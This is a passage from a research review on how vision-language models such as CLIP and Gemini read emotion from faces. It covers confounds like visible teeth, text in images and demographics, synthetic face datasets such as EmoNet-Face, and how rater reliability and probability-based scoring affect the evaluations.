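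Raised eyebrows are the strongest sign of a pleasant emotion in the regression, which is odd because they belong to the proposed expressions of fear and surprise. This association may come partly from the prompt, which included a sample answer for the model to imitate. The sample described a happy face with raised eyebrows, visible teeth, fully open lips and a smooth forehead, and gave it a valence of 0.85. Five of the seven features in the sample have valence coefficients that point in the same direction as the sample.

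The high percentages could also reflect consistency within the answer. In the sample, the emotion label comes first, then the facial features, then the valence and arousal ratings. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so after writing "Happiness" and "Raised" it may be more likely to give a high valence, whatever the face looks like. The field for whether teeth featured in the reasoning is even less informative, because the same prompt forbade any explanation beyond the structured answer.

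The most striking result concerns faces on which the model reported teeth that the annotator had not seen.

| Teeth in the image | Teeth in the model's report | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 65.9% | 0.475 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 50.1% | 0.420 |
| Hidden | Visible | 61.4% | 0.329 |

In the last row, the model labelled the great majority of faces happy, including every surprised one. Tsangko and colleagues take this as evidence that imagined teeth biased the model towards answering "happiness". However, its accuracy on these faces was 61.4%, higher than when it correctly reported hidden teeth. With so many "happiness" answers, accuracy could be that high only if a large share of the faces were happy. Many were probably closed-mouth smiles. The model may have judged them happy and then reported teeth because happy faces usually show them. It wrote the emotion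 label first, so the written report of teeth can't have influenced the label.

People respond to teeth as well. Earlier experiments cited in the study found that viewers rate open-mouth smiles as more pleasant and more intense. If teeth make a smile look happier to people, a component that responds somewhat more to a toothy smile is following the depicted emotion correctly. It would be making an error if it gave an angry face a higher happiness score because the face bared its teeth.

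### How teeth can look like emotion

To see how a dataset can hide that error, suppose we measure how strongly an attention head in a CLIP-style model pushes the image vector towards "happy", and get these invented average scores:

| | Teeth visible | Teeth hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Happy face | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Angry face | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The head responds to both emotion and visible teeth, but more to the teeth. Changing the face from angry to happy increases its response by 0.3, with or without visible teeth. Showing the teeth increases it by 0.5 for either emotion.

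Now suppose that 90% of the happy faces in a dataset show teeth and 10% of the angry ones do. The averages are

happy: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

angry: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

The gap is 0.70, which looks like a strong response to emotion, but more than half of it comes from teeth. In general, if a share p of the happy faces and a share q of the angry faces show teeth,

gap = 0.3 + 0.5 × (p − q)

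Tsangko and colleagues counted how often faces in AffectNet showed teeth, and found rates of 76% for happiness and 39% for anger. At those rates, the same head would show a gap of 0.48. If the rates were equal, the gap would be 0.3. In a collection of mostly closed-mouth smiles and snarls, where 10% of the happy faces and 90% of the angry ones show teeth, the gap would be −0.1, and the head would seem to respond more strongly to anger.

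Classification accuracy can mislead even more. Suppose we label faces with scores above 0.5 happy and the rest angry. Based on the average scores, all the faces with teeth would be labeled happy and all the others angry. These labels would be correct for 90% of the faces in the first dataset, even though they depend only on whether teeth are showing. If half the faces of each emotion showed teeth, the labels would be correct for 50%, the same as guessing.

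The remedy is to compare happy and angry faces that either both show teeth or both don't, which recovers the 0.3. This uses the first dataset inefficiently, because 100 happy and 100 angry faces would include only 10 happy faces without teeth and 10 angry faces with them. The comparison also corrects only for cues that someone has thought of and labeled. Raised cheeks, head tilt or a party hat could produce part of the remaining 0.3.

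### Written words

CLIP's response to text in images is much better documented than its response to visible teeth. When Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects, CLIP often classified the object as whatever was written on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text in photographs lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

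Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on each head separately in the last fifth of the network's layers. They then scored the resulting features in two ways. The Clarity Score measures how alike the images that activate a feature are. If N images activate it, and v₁ to v_N are their CLIP embeddings, the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

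clarity = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

The Clarity Score is high for a feature that activates on similar pictures, such as one for Siamese cats, and low for a feature that activates on pictures with only a string of letters in common. The text score uses images into which the team had inserted text at a known position, and uses gradients to estimate how much of a feature's activation comes from the patches containing that text. The two scores picked out roughly the same heads in the late layers, where heads with a low Clarity Score also tended to have a high text score.

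To test whether these heads cause the errors, Liu and colleagues stopped them from passing information from the image patches to the class token. They averaged the results over five CLIP models. With the heads chosen by Clarity Score, accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text rose from 55.1% to 69.9%, from 45.6% to 82.4%, and from 55.1% to 70.9%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by one percentage point. A second version reduced that drop to about 0.2 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text.

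The evidence so far concerns objects, such as a cat with "Goose" written across it. For emotion, the only evidence is that some of CLIP's emotion neurons respond to printed words as well as to faces. The object experiments make it likely that writing "happy" next to an angry face would make CLIP call the face happy, but the neuron responses don't show this. An experimenter could write "happy", "angry" or an unrelated word such as "table" on the same photographs and measure how much the emotion scores change, then repeat the test with the letter-reading heads suppressed.

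The intervention blocks everything a head takes from the patches, so if a letter-reading head also passed on information about mouths, the model would lose that too, and the loss would hardly show in ImageNet accuracy. Using the Clarity Score could also lead to choosing the wrong heads. A feature that responded to happiness in photographs, drawings and scenes would activate on images that look very different, so it might score as low as a feature for letters. The text score would be safer for choosing heads.

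Text in an image can also be legitimate evidence of emotion. If the film still of the smiling widower had the subtitle "I can't believe she's gone", viewers would use it to judge how he feels. A component that tracks depicted emotion should respond to that subtitle, but not to the word "joy" on a mourner's shopping bag.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

A person's gender, age or ethnicity should not change the emotion score of an otherwise identical expression, but a model can learn to use these traits if they correlate with emotions in its training data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) looked for such correlations in LAION-5B, the source of training data for many open CLIP models, including the five in the experiment on letter-reading heads. Men were over-represented among faces labelled angry or disgusted, and women among those labelled happy. People under 30 appeared less often than expected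 among faces labelled angry or disgusted. The associations with age were weak, and those with race were subtle and depended on which automatic classifier had labelled the faces. The classifiers' own biases may explain some of these patterns.

Weak associations can matter for individuals even when they hardly affect averages. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to its "happy" score whenever the face is a woman's, and that women make up 60% of the happy faces in a dataset and 40% of the angry ones. Gender then adds only 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02 to the gap between the average scores of happy and angry faces. A researcher studying the gap could ignore this, but every woman's score would still be 0.1 too high compared with the score of a man with the same expression.

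We also can't infer a model's biases from those in its training data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used eight image generators to make faces with and without a specified emotion, and compared the people shown. Specifying an emotion changed the distributions of race and attractiveness most and gender least, but in LAION-5B gender had the strongest association with emotion. Anger and disgust produced the largest changes in age. The generators differ from CLIP in training data and task, so neither pattern can replace a test of CLIP.

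*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared bias across age, gender and race in seven expression-recognition models, including a CLIP model. CLIP was the least biased on one of the four measures, which compares the balance between missed expressions and false alarms across groups, but a ResNet did best on the other three. Because the photographs show different people in each group, differences in error may reflect differences in the expressions themselves.

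Some of the evidence comes from other tasks. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) had generative models judge whether people in photographs had various personality traits. The models tended to assign negative traits to men and to people with darker skin. A model that rates a man as more hostile might also rate his neutral face as angrier, but this is an inference because the study didn't test emotion judgments. The gender-related heads in CLIP's occupation judgments are also indirect evidence. The neuron for Asian culture in CLIP's code for "pressured" is somewhat more direct, since it involves an emotion word.

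Changing only the person's gender would give a clearer answer. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) does this by rewriting image captions to describe a man or a woman and comparing the emotions that language models choose. The equivalent for faces is a pair of images with the same expression but different apparent genders. This is harder to make than a pair of captions, because changing a face's apparent gender can also change its brows and lips.

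### Scene and body

Surroundings are different from teeth or gender, because people rely on them to judge emotion and are often right to do so. A coffin is strong evidence that someone is sad, so SigLIP's pallbearer features for "sadness" don't necessarily show that it fails to read faces.

For some intense emotions, the face alone may be nearly useless. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, studied reactions at peak intensity, such as those of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell positive from negative situations when they saw only the body, but not when they saw only the face. When they saw both, they perceived the face itself as positive or negative, although it carried no such information. Half the participants mistakenly credited the face for their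 judgments, Todorov told The Daily Princetonian in *body language critical in signaling emotion* (2013).

For photographs like these, a component that ignored the body would get the depicted emotion wrong. But people don't always favour the body over the face. A review, *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, reports that the influence of each depends on how clear it is, and that people respond more slowly and less accurately when the two conflict. *Beyond Faces* found that backgrounds also affect people's judgments of a whole group's emotion, with positive backgrounds making them more positive and negative backgrounds more negative.

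*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) measured how people combine facial expressions with context when judging emotion. The study used 100 seven-second videos of players who had just learned the result of a round in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either splits a pot of lottery tickets or tries to steal it. Some annotators saw only the player's face, some read only a description of the game and its result, and some had both. Each video received 20 ratings in each condition.

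A standard model of such judgments, Bayesian cue integration, combines the probability of an emotion e given the face f with its probability given the context c:

P(e | f, c) ∝ P(e | f) · P(e | c) / P(e)

Suppose the widower's face alone gives a 0.8 probability of happiness and 0.2 of grief, while the funeral alone gives 0.1 and 0.9. If both emotions are equally likely beforehand, multiplying the probabilities for each emotion gives 0.08 for happiness and 0.18 for grief, so the combined judgment is 31% happiness and 69% grief.

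Han and Gratch added a weight w for how expressive the face is:

P(e | f, c) ∝ P(e | f)ʷ · P(e | c)¹⁻ʷ / P(e)

If the widower were grinning broadly and w were 0.9, the judgment would shift to 74% happiness. The weighted version fitted people's answers better, raising the correlation for valence from 0.743 to 0.870. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgments made with both face and context were closer to the face-only judgments. For the least expressive third, face and context counted about equally. The videos contained many smiles, so the balance may differ for other expressions.

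GPT-4o-mini also came closer to people's judgments when it had the context. With only four frames of the face, its valence ratings correlated at 0.201 with those of the annotators who had both sources. Adding the result of the game raised this to 0.584, and telling the model how expressive the face was raised it to 0.680. The model received the context as text, so the experiment shows that it can combine a face with a known situation but doesn't test whether it can recognise the situation from a picture.

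*A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) combines body and scene cues in one system, with one branch for a crop of the person's body and CLIP's image encoder for the whole scene. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) instead prompts generative models to look for bodily signs of emotion. This raised F1 by 3 to more than 15 points over a plain question, so the models could evidently get more from bodies than they did by default.

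*MASP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds six modules to a Qwen2-VL model, each trained to extract one kind of information: facial expression, scene, objects, human action, brightness or colourfulness. Used one at a time, the scene module gave the highest accuracy on FI, a collection of pictures from Flickr and Instagram, and the brightness module did best on another collection, Emotion6. These results don't show that faces matter less than scenes and lighting, because the labels, like EmoSet's, describe the emotion a picture evokes in its viewers, not the emotion of anyone in it. The model also processed the whole image as usual in every test. On FI, it reached 76.6% with a trained prompt and no modules, an average of 78.7% with one module and 80.1% with all six, so the six modules together added only 3.5 percentage points.

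A component's response should change with the scene about as much as viewers' judgments of the same images do. For example, viewers will probably ignore a coffin in a shop window behind a laughing couple, so a component that responds as if the couple were grieving is responding to the coffin rather than the couple's emotion.

### Faces in motion

The film still also removes movement, and with it much of what people use to read a face. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested eight generative models on two collections of video clips, MAFW with 11 emotion labels and DFEW with seven. Within each collection, they used the same number of clips for every label, for a total of 495 clips from MAFW and 700 from DFEW. For comparison, they trained two specialised video classifiers on the remaining clips, which they did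 not use to train the generative models.

They then shuffled the frames of every clip. The table gives F1 scores for the original and shuffled clips.

| Model | MAFW, original | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, original | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
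| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.453 |

The specialised classifiers lost about 15% of their scores, while the generative models lost little or nothing. The generative models evidently treat a clip as a set of separate pictures, so they can't distinguish a smile that fades into a frown from the reverse. The title's claim that these models struggle is less well supported for the strongest one, Gemini, which beat both specialised classifiers on DFEW and one of them on MAFW.

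Agarwal and colleagues argue that the models default to common emotion labels. The models often labeled disappointment as sadness but rarely the reverse. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Across the 11 MAFW emotions, its scores correlated at 0.79 with how often the English emotion words appear in books, which the researchers used as a stand-in for how common the words are in training data.

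The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because rare words may also name emotions with less distinctive faces. The specialised classifiers had similar trouble with helplessness and disappointment. There is better evidence from further training Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers for each emotion, which made its answers more even and improved its performance on the rarer emotions. If a model applies a common label such as "sadness" to many kinds of unhappy faces, a component that seems to respond to sadness may respond to unhappiness in general, and testing it only on happy and sad faces wouldn't reveal the difference.

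Agarwal and colleagues also tried to direct Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the face by drawing a red circle around it. If the surroundings had been distracting the model, this should have helped, but F1 on MAFW went from 0.245 to 0.239. They count this as a decline and attribute it to the circle making the images unlike those in training. But there was effectively no change, since average recall rose slightly, by the equivalent of about two clips out of 495. The circle also left the whole scene visible, so we can't tell from the result whether the model had been using the face or the background. Cropping the clips to the face would have tested that directly.

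Written descriptions helped more. When the same model described the facial movements in frames it normally skipped, then received these descriptions together with the usual frames, F1 rose to 0.273. Qwen2.5-VL could therefore extract some useful information about facial movement when asked to describe it, even though it made little use of movement when asked to name the emotion.

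## What can computer-generated faces show?

With computer-generated faces, an experimenter can choose the person, the lighting and the expression, and so can compare different expressions on the same person in the same light. Photographs rarely allow such controlled comparisons. In AffectNet, for example, the happy and angry faces belong to different people in different light, and more of the happy faces show teeth.

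Computer-generated faces don't belong to real people, so researchers can publish them without exposing anyone's face. Researchers can ask for equal numbers of 70-year-old women and 30-year-old men, a balance they would struggle to find in photos from the web. They can also ask for emotions that photo collections leave out. For example, none of AffectNet's eight labels is embarrassment or relief.

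### Prompts and sliders

A text-to-image model generates a portrait from a written prompt. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. The experimenter controls the prompt, and the model fills in the details it leaves open, such as skin texture or how far the lips part.

Software renders a face from a three-dimensional model of a head, as it does for a character in a video game. The experimenter sets numerical controls that move the surface of the face, and the software computes the picture for a given camera and light. If the controls correspond to action units, the experimenter can raise the lip corners (action unit 12) halfway, leave the brows unchanged and render the same head again.

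Suppose an experimenter renders 20 heads in three kinds of light, with five strengths of action unit 12 (pulled lip corners) and with or without action unit 6 (raised cheeks). In the resulting 20 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 600 images, head, lighting and the two action units are all uncorrelated with each other. If a neuron's activation rises with action unit 12 on every head and in every light, the lip corners are causing the rise, which no collection of photographs can show as directly.

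The settings specify a facial expression but not a depicted emotion, so the experimenter still has to ask viewers what emotion they see in action units 6 + 12 on each head. An experimenter who instead labels the faces with the proposed expressions of basic emotion theory will find only components that match those prototypes. Rendered skin can also look artificial, and CLIP has neurons that respond to how a picture was made, so a weak response may be due to the rendering style. If the controls move independently, some settings will produce faces that no human muscles could make.

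### EmoNet-Face-HQ

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents three collections of portraits made with text-to-image models. The largest has 203,201 images labeled by Google's Gemini models, and another has 19,999 images with yes-or-no judgments from people. The third, EmoNet-Face-HQ, is the test set, with 2,500 images and the most detailed ratings.

The team had GPT-4 extract emotion nouns from the *Handbook of Emotions*, then grouped the resulting 170 terms into 40 categories with the help of psychologists. The categories include elation, shame, bitterness and jealousy, but also bodily states such as fatigue, pain and intoxication.

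Midjourney v6, Flux-Dev and Flux-Pro generated the 2,500 portraits. Each prompt asked for a close-up of a person and specified their age, gender, ethnic background and apparent emotion. The people described were 45% men, 45% women and 10% non-binary, with ages from 20 to 80 and 14 ethnic backgrounds. The prompts also asked for neutral backgrounds, which removes most of the scene. The team then checked the images by hand and rejected those with visual faults or ambiguous expressions, so the remaining expressions are probably easier to read than those on ordinary faces.

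Four raters with a background in psychology, from a pool of eight, scored each portrait on all 40 categories, from 0 (absent) to 7 (very strong). They were told to rate what the person appears to be feeling, so the ratings concern depicted emotion. They were also told to trust their gut feeling and to skip categories they considered irrelevant, which the rating platform recorded as 0.

The team measured agreement between pairs of raters with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. If O(i, j) is how often one rater gives i while the other gives j, and E(i, j) is how often this would happen by chance,

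κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The average over all pairs and categories was only 0.20. For single categories, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table combines the team's values with some from *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the ratings.

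| Category | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Elation | 0.58 |
| Amusement | 0.56 |
| Anger | 0.46 |
| Astonishment or surprise | 0.44 |
| Gratitude | 0.30 |
| Fear | 0.30 |
| Average of all 40 | 0.19 |
| Contemplation | −0.02 |
| Concentration | −0.02 |
| Interest | −0.08 |

Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but their charts mark 0.67 as the threshold for acceptable agreement, and no category reaches it. Because agreement varies so much between categories, they argue that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguous faces rather than careless raters. Agreement would also vary if the raters understood words such as "interest" and "contemplation" differently, or if some skipped categories that others filled in.

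### How good is an average of four ratings?

Low agreement between raters limits how well any neuron can match their average. Suppose four people rate how sad some faces look, and the ratings of any two of them correlate at 0.3. We can treat each rating as the sum of a part that all raters share and a part that is peculiar to one rater, and scale the ratings so that their variance is 1. The shared part then has a variance of 0.3 and the individual part has 0.7. Averaging four ratings leaves the shared part at 0.3 but reduces the individual part to 0.7/4 = 0.175. The reliability of the average is the shared part's proportion of the total:

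0.3 / (0.3 + 0.175) = 0.63

For k raters with an average correlation of r, the general formula (the Spearman–Brown formula) is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which gives 4(0.3) / (1 + 3(0.3)) = 0.63 again. A neuron that measured the shared part perfectly would correlate with the average rating at √0.63, or about 0.79. A neuron that correlates with it at 0.6 is therefore doing better than it seems, because 0.6 is about three quarters of the maximum.

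| Average correlation between raters | Reliability of four raters' average | Highest expected correlation with that average | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4 |

Weighted kappa is close to a correlation when raters use the scale in similar ways, so the row for 0.2 roughly describes EmoNet-Face-HQ as a whole. Raters agree more on elation and amusement than in the last row. Their ratings of interest don't appear to have anything in common that a neuron could track, so we can conclude little from a neuron's failure to match them.

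Adding raters reduces individual noise but not shared mistakes. If all the raters mistake deep wrinkles for sadness, the formula counts the error as part of the signal, and a neuron that responds to wrinkles will match the average rating better because of it.

The same arithmetic applies when a study compares a model with one expert at a time. If two experts correlate at 0.3, a perfect measure of what they share would correlate with either of them at √0.3, or about 0.55. The correlation between the experts is lower because the second expert's ratings also contain noise. A model can therefore agree with an expert better than another expert does without being more perceptive than experts.

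### Reading the answer from text or from probabilities

Schuhmann and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini, on the 2,500 portraits. They concluded that, on average, these models did not reliably do better than random guessing. Hallmen and colleagues used the same images, expert ratings and kappa measure but changed how the models had to answer, and got a very different result.

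In the original test, a model wrote a list of emotions with a rating for each. A program then extracted the ratings and entered 0 for every emotion missing from the list. One of the two prompts required exactly 25 emotions, although the experts marked about eight per face. A model that detected only three therefore had to add 22 that it had not detected. In the published version of their study, Schuhmann and colleagues also counted refusals and unreadable replies as zero agreement.

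Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with individual experts differed greatly between the benchmark's two prompts. When it had to name 25 emotions, its kappa was −0.001. With the other prompt, which included worked examples and set no fixed number, it named about five emotions per face and its kappa was 0.432. The prompt doesn't explain every failure, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.000 without having to name 25 emotions.

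Hallmen and colleagues then replaced the written list with 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express X?". Instead of reading a written answer, the team added up the probabilities that the model gave to the various spellings of "yes" as its next word, did the same for "no", and computed

P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

To compare this number with ratings from 0 to 7, they ranked the images by P(yes) and converted the ranks to ratings. For example, if the experts rated a category as absent 80% of the time, the 80% of images with the lowest P(yes) got a 0, and the rest got ratings from 1 to 7 in the same proportions as the experts' ratings. The team worked out this conversion on half of the images and applied it to the other half, so that no image's own ratings could influence its score. They converted the parsed ratings the same way.

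Ranking portraits by the probability a model gives an emotion can preserve information that the model's written list of emotions leaves out. Three of the four experts saw some elation in one portrait, but Gemma-4-12B named ten emotions for it without including elation. When asked about elation directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.011, which was still higher than for 84% of the other portraits.

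The team tested eleven open-weight models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The main results cover the five categories on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Two experts agree on these categories with a kappa of 0.468.

| Model | Parsed text | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.482 | 0.592 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.423 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.463 | 0.570 |
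| Gemma-4-12B | 0.503 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.496 | 0.563 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.412 | 0.557 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 0.288 | 0.542 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.467 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.447 | 0.532 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.403 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.296 | 0.513 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.553 |

The average model agreed with an expert less than a second expert did when scored on parsed text, but all eleven models agreed more when scored on P(yes). The same pattern held across all 40 categories. Two experts agreed at 0.202, while the models averaged 0.135 with parsed text and every model scored significantly above 0.202 with P(yes). Anger was an exception among the five main categories, where the models averaged 0.458, just below the experts' 0.468.

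As explained above, beating a single expert is a modest standard. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a perfect measure could agree with an expert at about 0.68, while two experts agree with each other at 0.468. Hallmen and colleagues also used a stricter comparison, in which the average of three experts predicts the fourth. That average scored 0.563, and the models scored 0.543 in the same comparison. Only GLM-4.6V-Flash was significantly better than the three experts' average.

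To see where the improvement comes from, the team also had the models rate 500 of the images one category at a time, using a single digit. Agreement between two experts on these images is 0.454.

| Way of answering | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written list, parsed | 0.41 |
| One category at a time, the digit the model writes | 0.472 |
| One category at a time, average of the digits weighted by probability | 0.521 |
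| One category at a time, P(yes) | 0.527 |

About half of the gain comes from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from reading the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. Asking for a digit instead of yes or no makes almost no difference.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the conversion by rank. When the team instead multiplied P(yes) by 7 and rounded it, the average was 0.415, compared with 0.394 for the unconverted text ratings, and only two models were significantly better than a second expert. So the models are good at ordering faces by how elated they look, but their probabilities don't match the experts' scale unless they are converted using the experts' own ratings. The team also had to begin four models' answers with "Answer:". Without it, three of them started with something other than yes or no, and the fourth scored much lower.

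These results suggest that an ablation experiment can miss a head's effect if it measures only the text the model writes, as in the experiment that inverted attention heads and counted the emotion words in captions. For example, ablating a head could lower P(yes) for elation from 0.06 to 0.01 without changing any of the text.

Agreement with experts doesn't show which cues a model uses, whatever form its answers take. This also applies to the specialised model that Schuhmann and colleagues trained, which feeds frozen image embeddings from SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, into 40 small networks. Its two versions score 0.555 and 0.539 on the five main categories. SigLIP2's embeddings must therefore contain a lot of information about how these faces look to people, but containing that information counts as representation only in the weakest sense.

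### A prompt is an instruction

The emotion word in a prompt records only what the experimenter asked for, so it may not be an accurate label for the face. The generator may have drawn a pleasant smile for "gratitude", "relief" and "hope" alike. Researchers may still use the prompt as the label because rating thousands of portraits is expensive.

In the collection of 19,999 portraits, raters often didn't see the target emotion, which was presumably the one in the prompt. A first rater saw it in 14,670 images, or 73%. A second rater confirmed it in 11,018 of those, or 55% of the original number. The team reports 82% agreement for the third round. If that is the share a third rater confirmed, about 9,100 images remain, or 45% of the original number. The raters answered a yes-or-no question that named the emotion, which probably made them more likely to see it.

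Results for rarer emotions were no better. The team generated extra portraits of emotions such as infatuation and embarrassment, then asked Gemini to rate them and gave it a hint about which emotion each image might show. Gemini rated the suggested emotion above 0 in only about half of these images.

If half the portraits labeled "embarrassed" don't look embarrassed to anyone, a component that tracks depicted embarrassment perfectly will appear to miss half of them. A component that responds to something the generator often includes in these portraits, such as a hand near the mouth, could score higher. Using viewers' ratings as labels avoids this problem but introduces the rater noise described above. Keeping only the portraits on which all raters agree reduces that noise, but then the test covers only the most obvious faces, and a component that misses subtle expressions will pass.

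### What changes along with the emotion

Generated expressions can be stronger than the ones people show in everyday life. One EmoNet-Face-HQ prompt includes the phrase "strong facial expression of triumph, superiority", and screening out ambiguous faces makes strong expressions even more common in the collection. The team also rejected two other generators, Juggernaut-XL and Kolors, because they often produced faults, such as exaggerated wrinkles, that were hard to prevent with better prompts. This evidence is limited, since nobody compared the portraits with natural expressions. Exaggerated wrinkles are still a problem here because wrinkles also form around the eyes when someone smiles, between the brows when someone frowns, and across the face with age.

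*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that generators can also change a person's apparent age or ethnicity when the prompt names an emotion. Schuhmann and colleagues counter this by stating the age, gender and ethnic background in the prompt, but the generated faces may still differ in these traits from one emotion to another. Suppose portraits of "an angry woman of 40" look five years older than portraits of "a happy woman of 40", and an attention head adds 0.02 to its "angry" score for every year of apparent age. The head will then score the angry portraits 0.1 higher, even if expression has no effect on its score. Lighting could cause the same kind of error if a generator drew sad faces in dimmer light.

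As with visible teeth, the remedy is to compare angry and happy portraits that match in other ways. Viewers can estimate age and strength of expression, and a program can measure brightness. But an unmeasured property, such as hairstyle, could still produce a false gap.

Neutral faces can also be used to check whether a component responds to age when there is little or no expression. Schuhmann and colleagues generated 1,700 neutral portraits of people of different ages, backgrounds and genders to correct their specialised model. They subtracted the model's average rating of these faces from all its later ratings. A single average can't correct a bias that affects only older faces, but the same portraits could reveal a response to age if results were averaged separately for each age group.

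A stronger test is to generate images in pairs, using the same starting noise and changing only the emotion word in the prompt. Comparing the component's response within each pair mostly cancels out differences between people. But a text-to-image model generates the whole picture again from the changed prompt, so the hair, lighting or head angle may change along with the mouth. Someone has to check the pairs and discard those where this happens.

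### Generators that contain a CLIP text encoder

CLIP's two encoders were trained together, so associations in one are likely to appear in the other. Suppose training captions with the word "sad" often accompanied pictures of old people. The text encoder may then place "sad" near "old", and the image encoder may place pictures of old people near "sad". An image generator that uses this text encoder might draw older people when the prompt includes "sad" but no age. If an experimenter then tests CLIP's image encoder on these portraits, part of its success at recognizing sadness will come from the shared association with age.

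Several well-known generators have CLIP-based text encoders, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion (*Survey of Video Diffusion Models*, 2025). CLIP was the only text encoder in the first version of Stable Diffusion, according to *Generative Models* (2026), and the successor, SDXL, has two CLIP encoders. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 combine two CLIP encoders with T5, a Google language model.

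FLUX.1 matters most for EmoNet-Face because Flux models generated all the portraits in the two larger collections and some of those in the test set. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that FLUX.1 gets detailed information about each part of the prompt from T5 and a single summary vector for the whole prompt from CLIP. T5 was trained only on text, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) points out, so it can't have learned associations directly from pictures.

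| Generator | Text encoders | What CLIP provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | One CLIP encoder | All the information about the prompt |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | All the information about the prompt |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Part of the detailed information |
| FLUX.1 | One CLIP encoder and T5 | One summary vector |
| Midjourney v6 | Not public | Unknown |

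The summary vector may have little influence. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, set it to zero in a fast version of the model, FLUX schnell, and compared the images with the originals. The images hardly changed for 1,000 long prompts. For 1,000 short prompts of about ten tokens, they changed noticeably, and a score for how well they matched the prompt and appealed to people fell from 6.2 to 4.5. Removing the vector from another generator, HiDream-Fast, had no effect at either length. The prompts for EmoNet-Face are fairly long, with a description of the person and a string of synonyms for the emotion, so CLIP probably had little influence on the Flux portraits.

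That evidence is about general image quality in a different version of FLUX.1, not emotion. Starodubcev and colleagues could change details such as the length of a person's hair by amplifying the summary vector, so the vector can affect how people look. A direct test would be to generate the same portraits with and without the vector and check whether the emotion scores of the component under study change.

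Generators also vary in how closely their encoders match the model under study. FLUX.1-dev uses a ViT-L/14 encoder, according to Remudl's *clip-vit-L-14*, a repackaged copy of the encoder file. But ViT-L/14 is a design, and CLIP models with that design can have different weights and training data. Two such models may share many associations, but not necessarily all.

Testing CLIP with a generator that has no CLIP encoder, such as the original COSMOS model, removes the direct connection between the two. They can still be connected indirectly, because image generators also learn from pictures with captions. If old people often appear next to the word "sad" in both sets of training data, both models can learn the association separately. For generative vision-language models, avoiding CLIP may not be enough. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* reports that some newer video generators, including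 HunyuanVideo, encode the prompt with a multimodal language model, which the generator and the model under study could share.

### From portraits to photographs

A component that responds to generated faces may behave differently with real ones. Two results are relevant, but both concern whole models rather than components.

Schuhmann and colleagues trained the larger version of their specialised model only on generated portraits, then tested it on 31,002 faces from AffectNet. Its average accuracy was 76%, with 99% for happy and surprised faces, 41% for disgusted ones and 29% for contemptuous ones. However, they counted an emotion as present if the model gave any matching category a probability above 3.75%. Several emotions can pass such a low threshold on the same face, so the high figures may be partly due to the model detecting surprise too readily.

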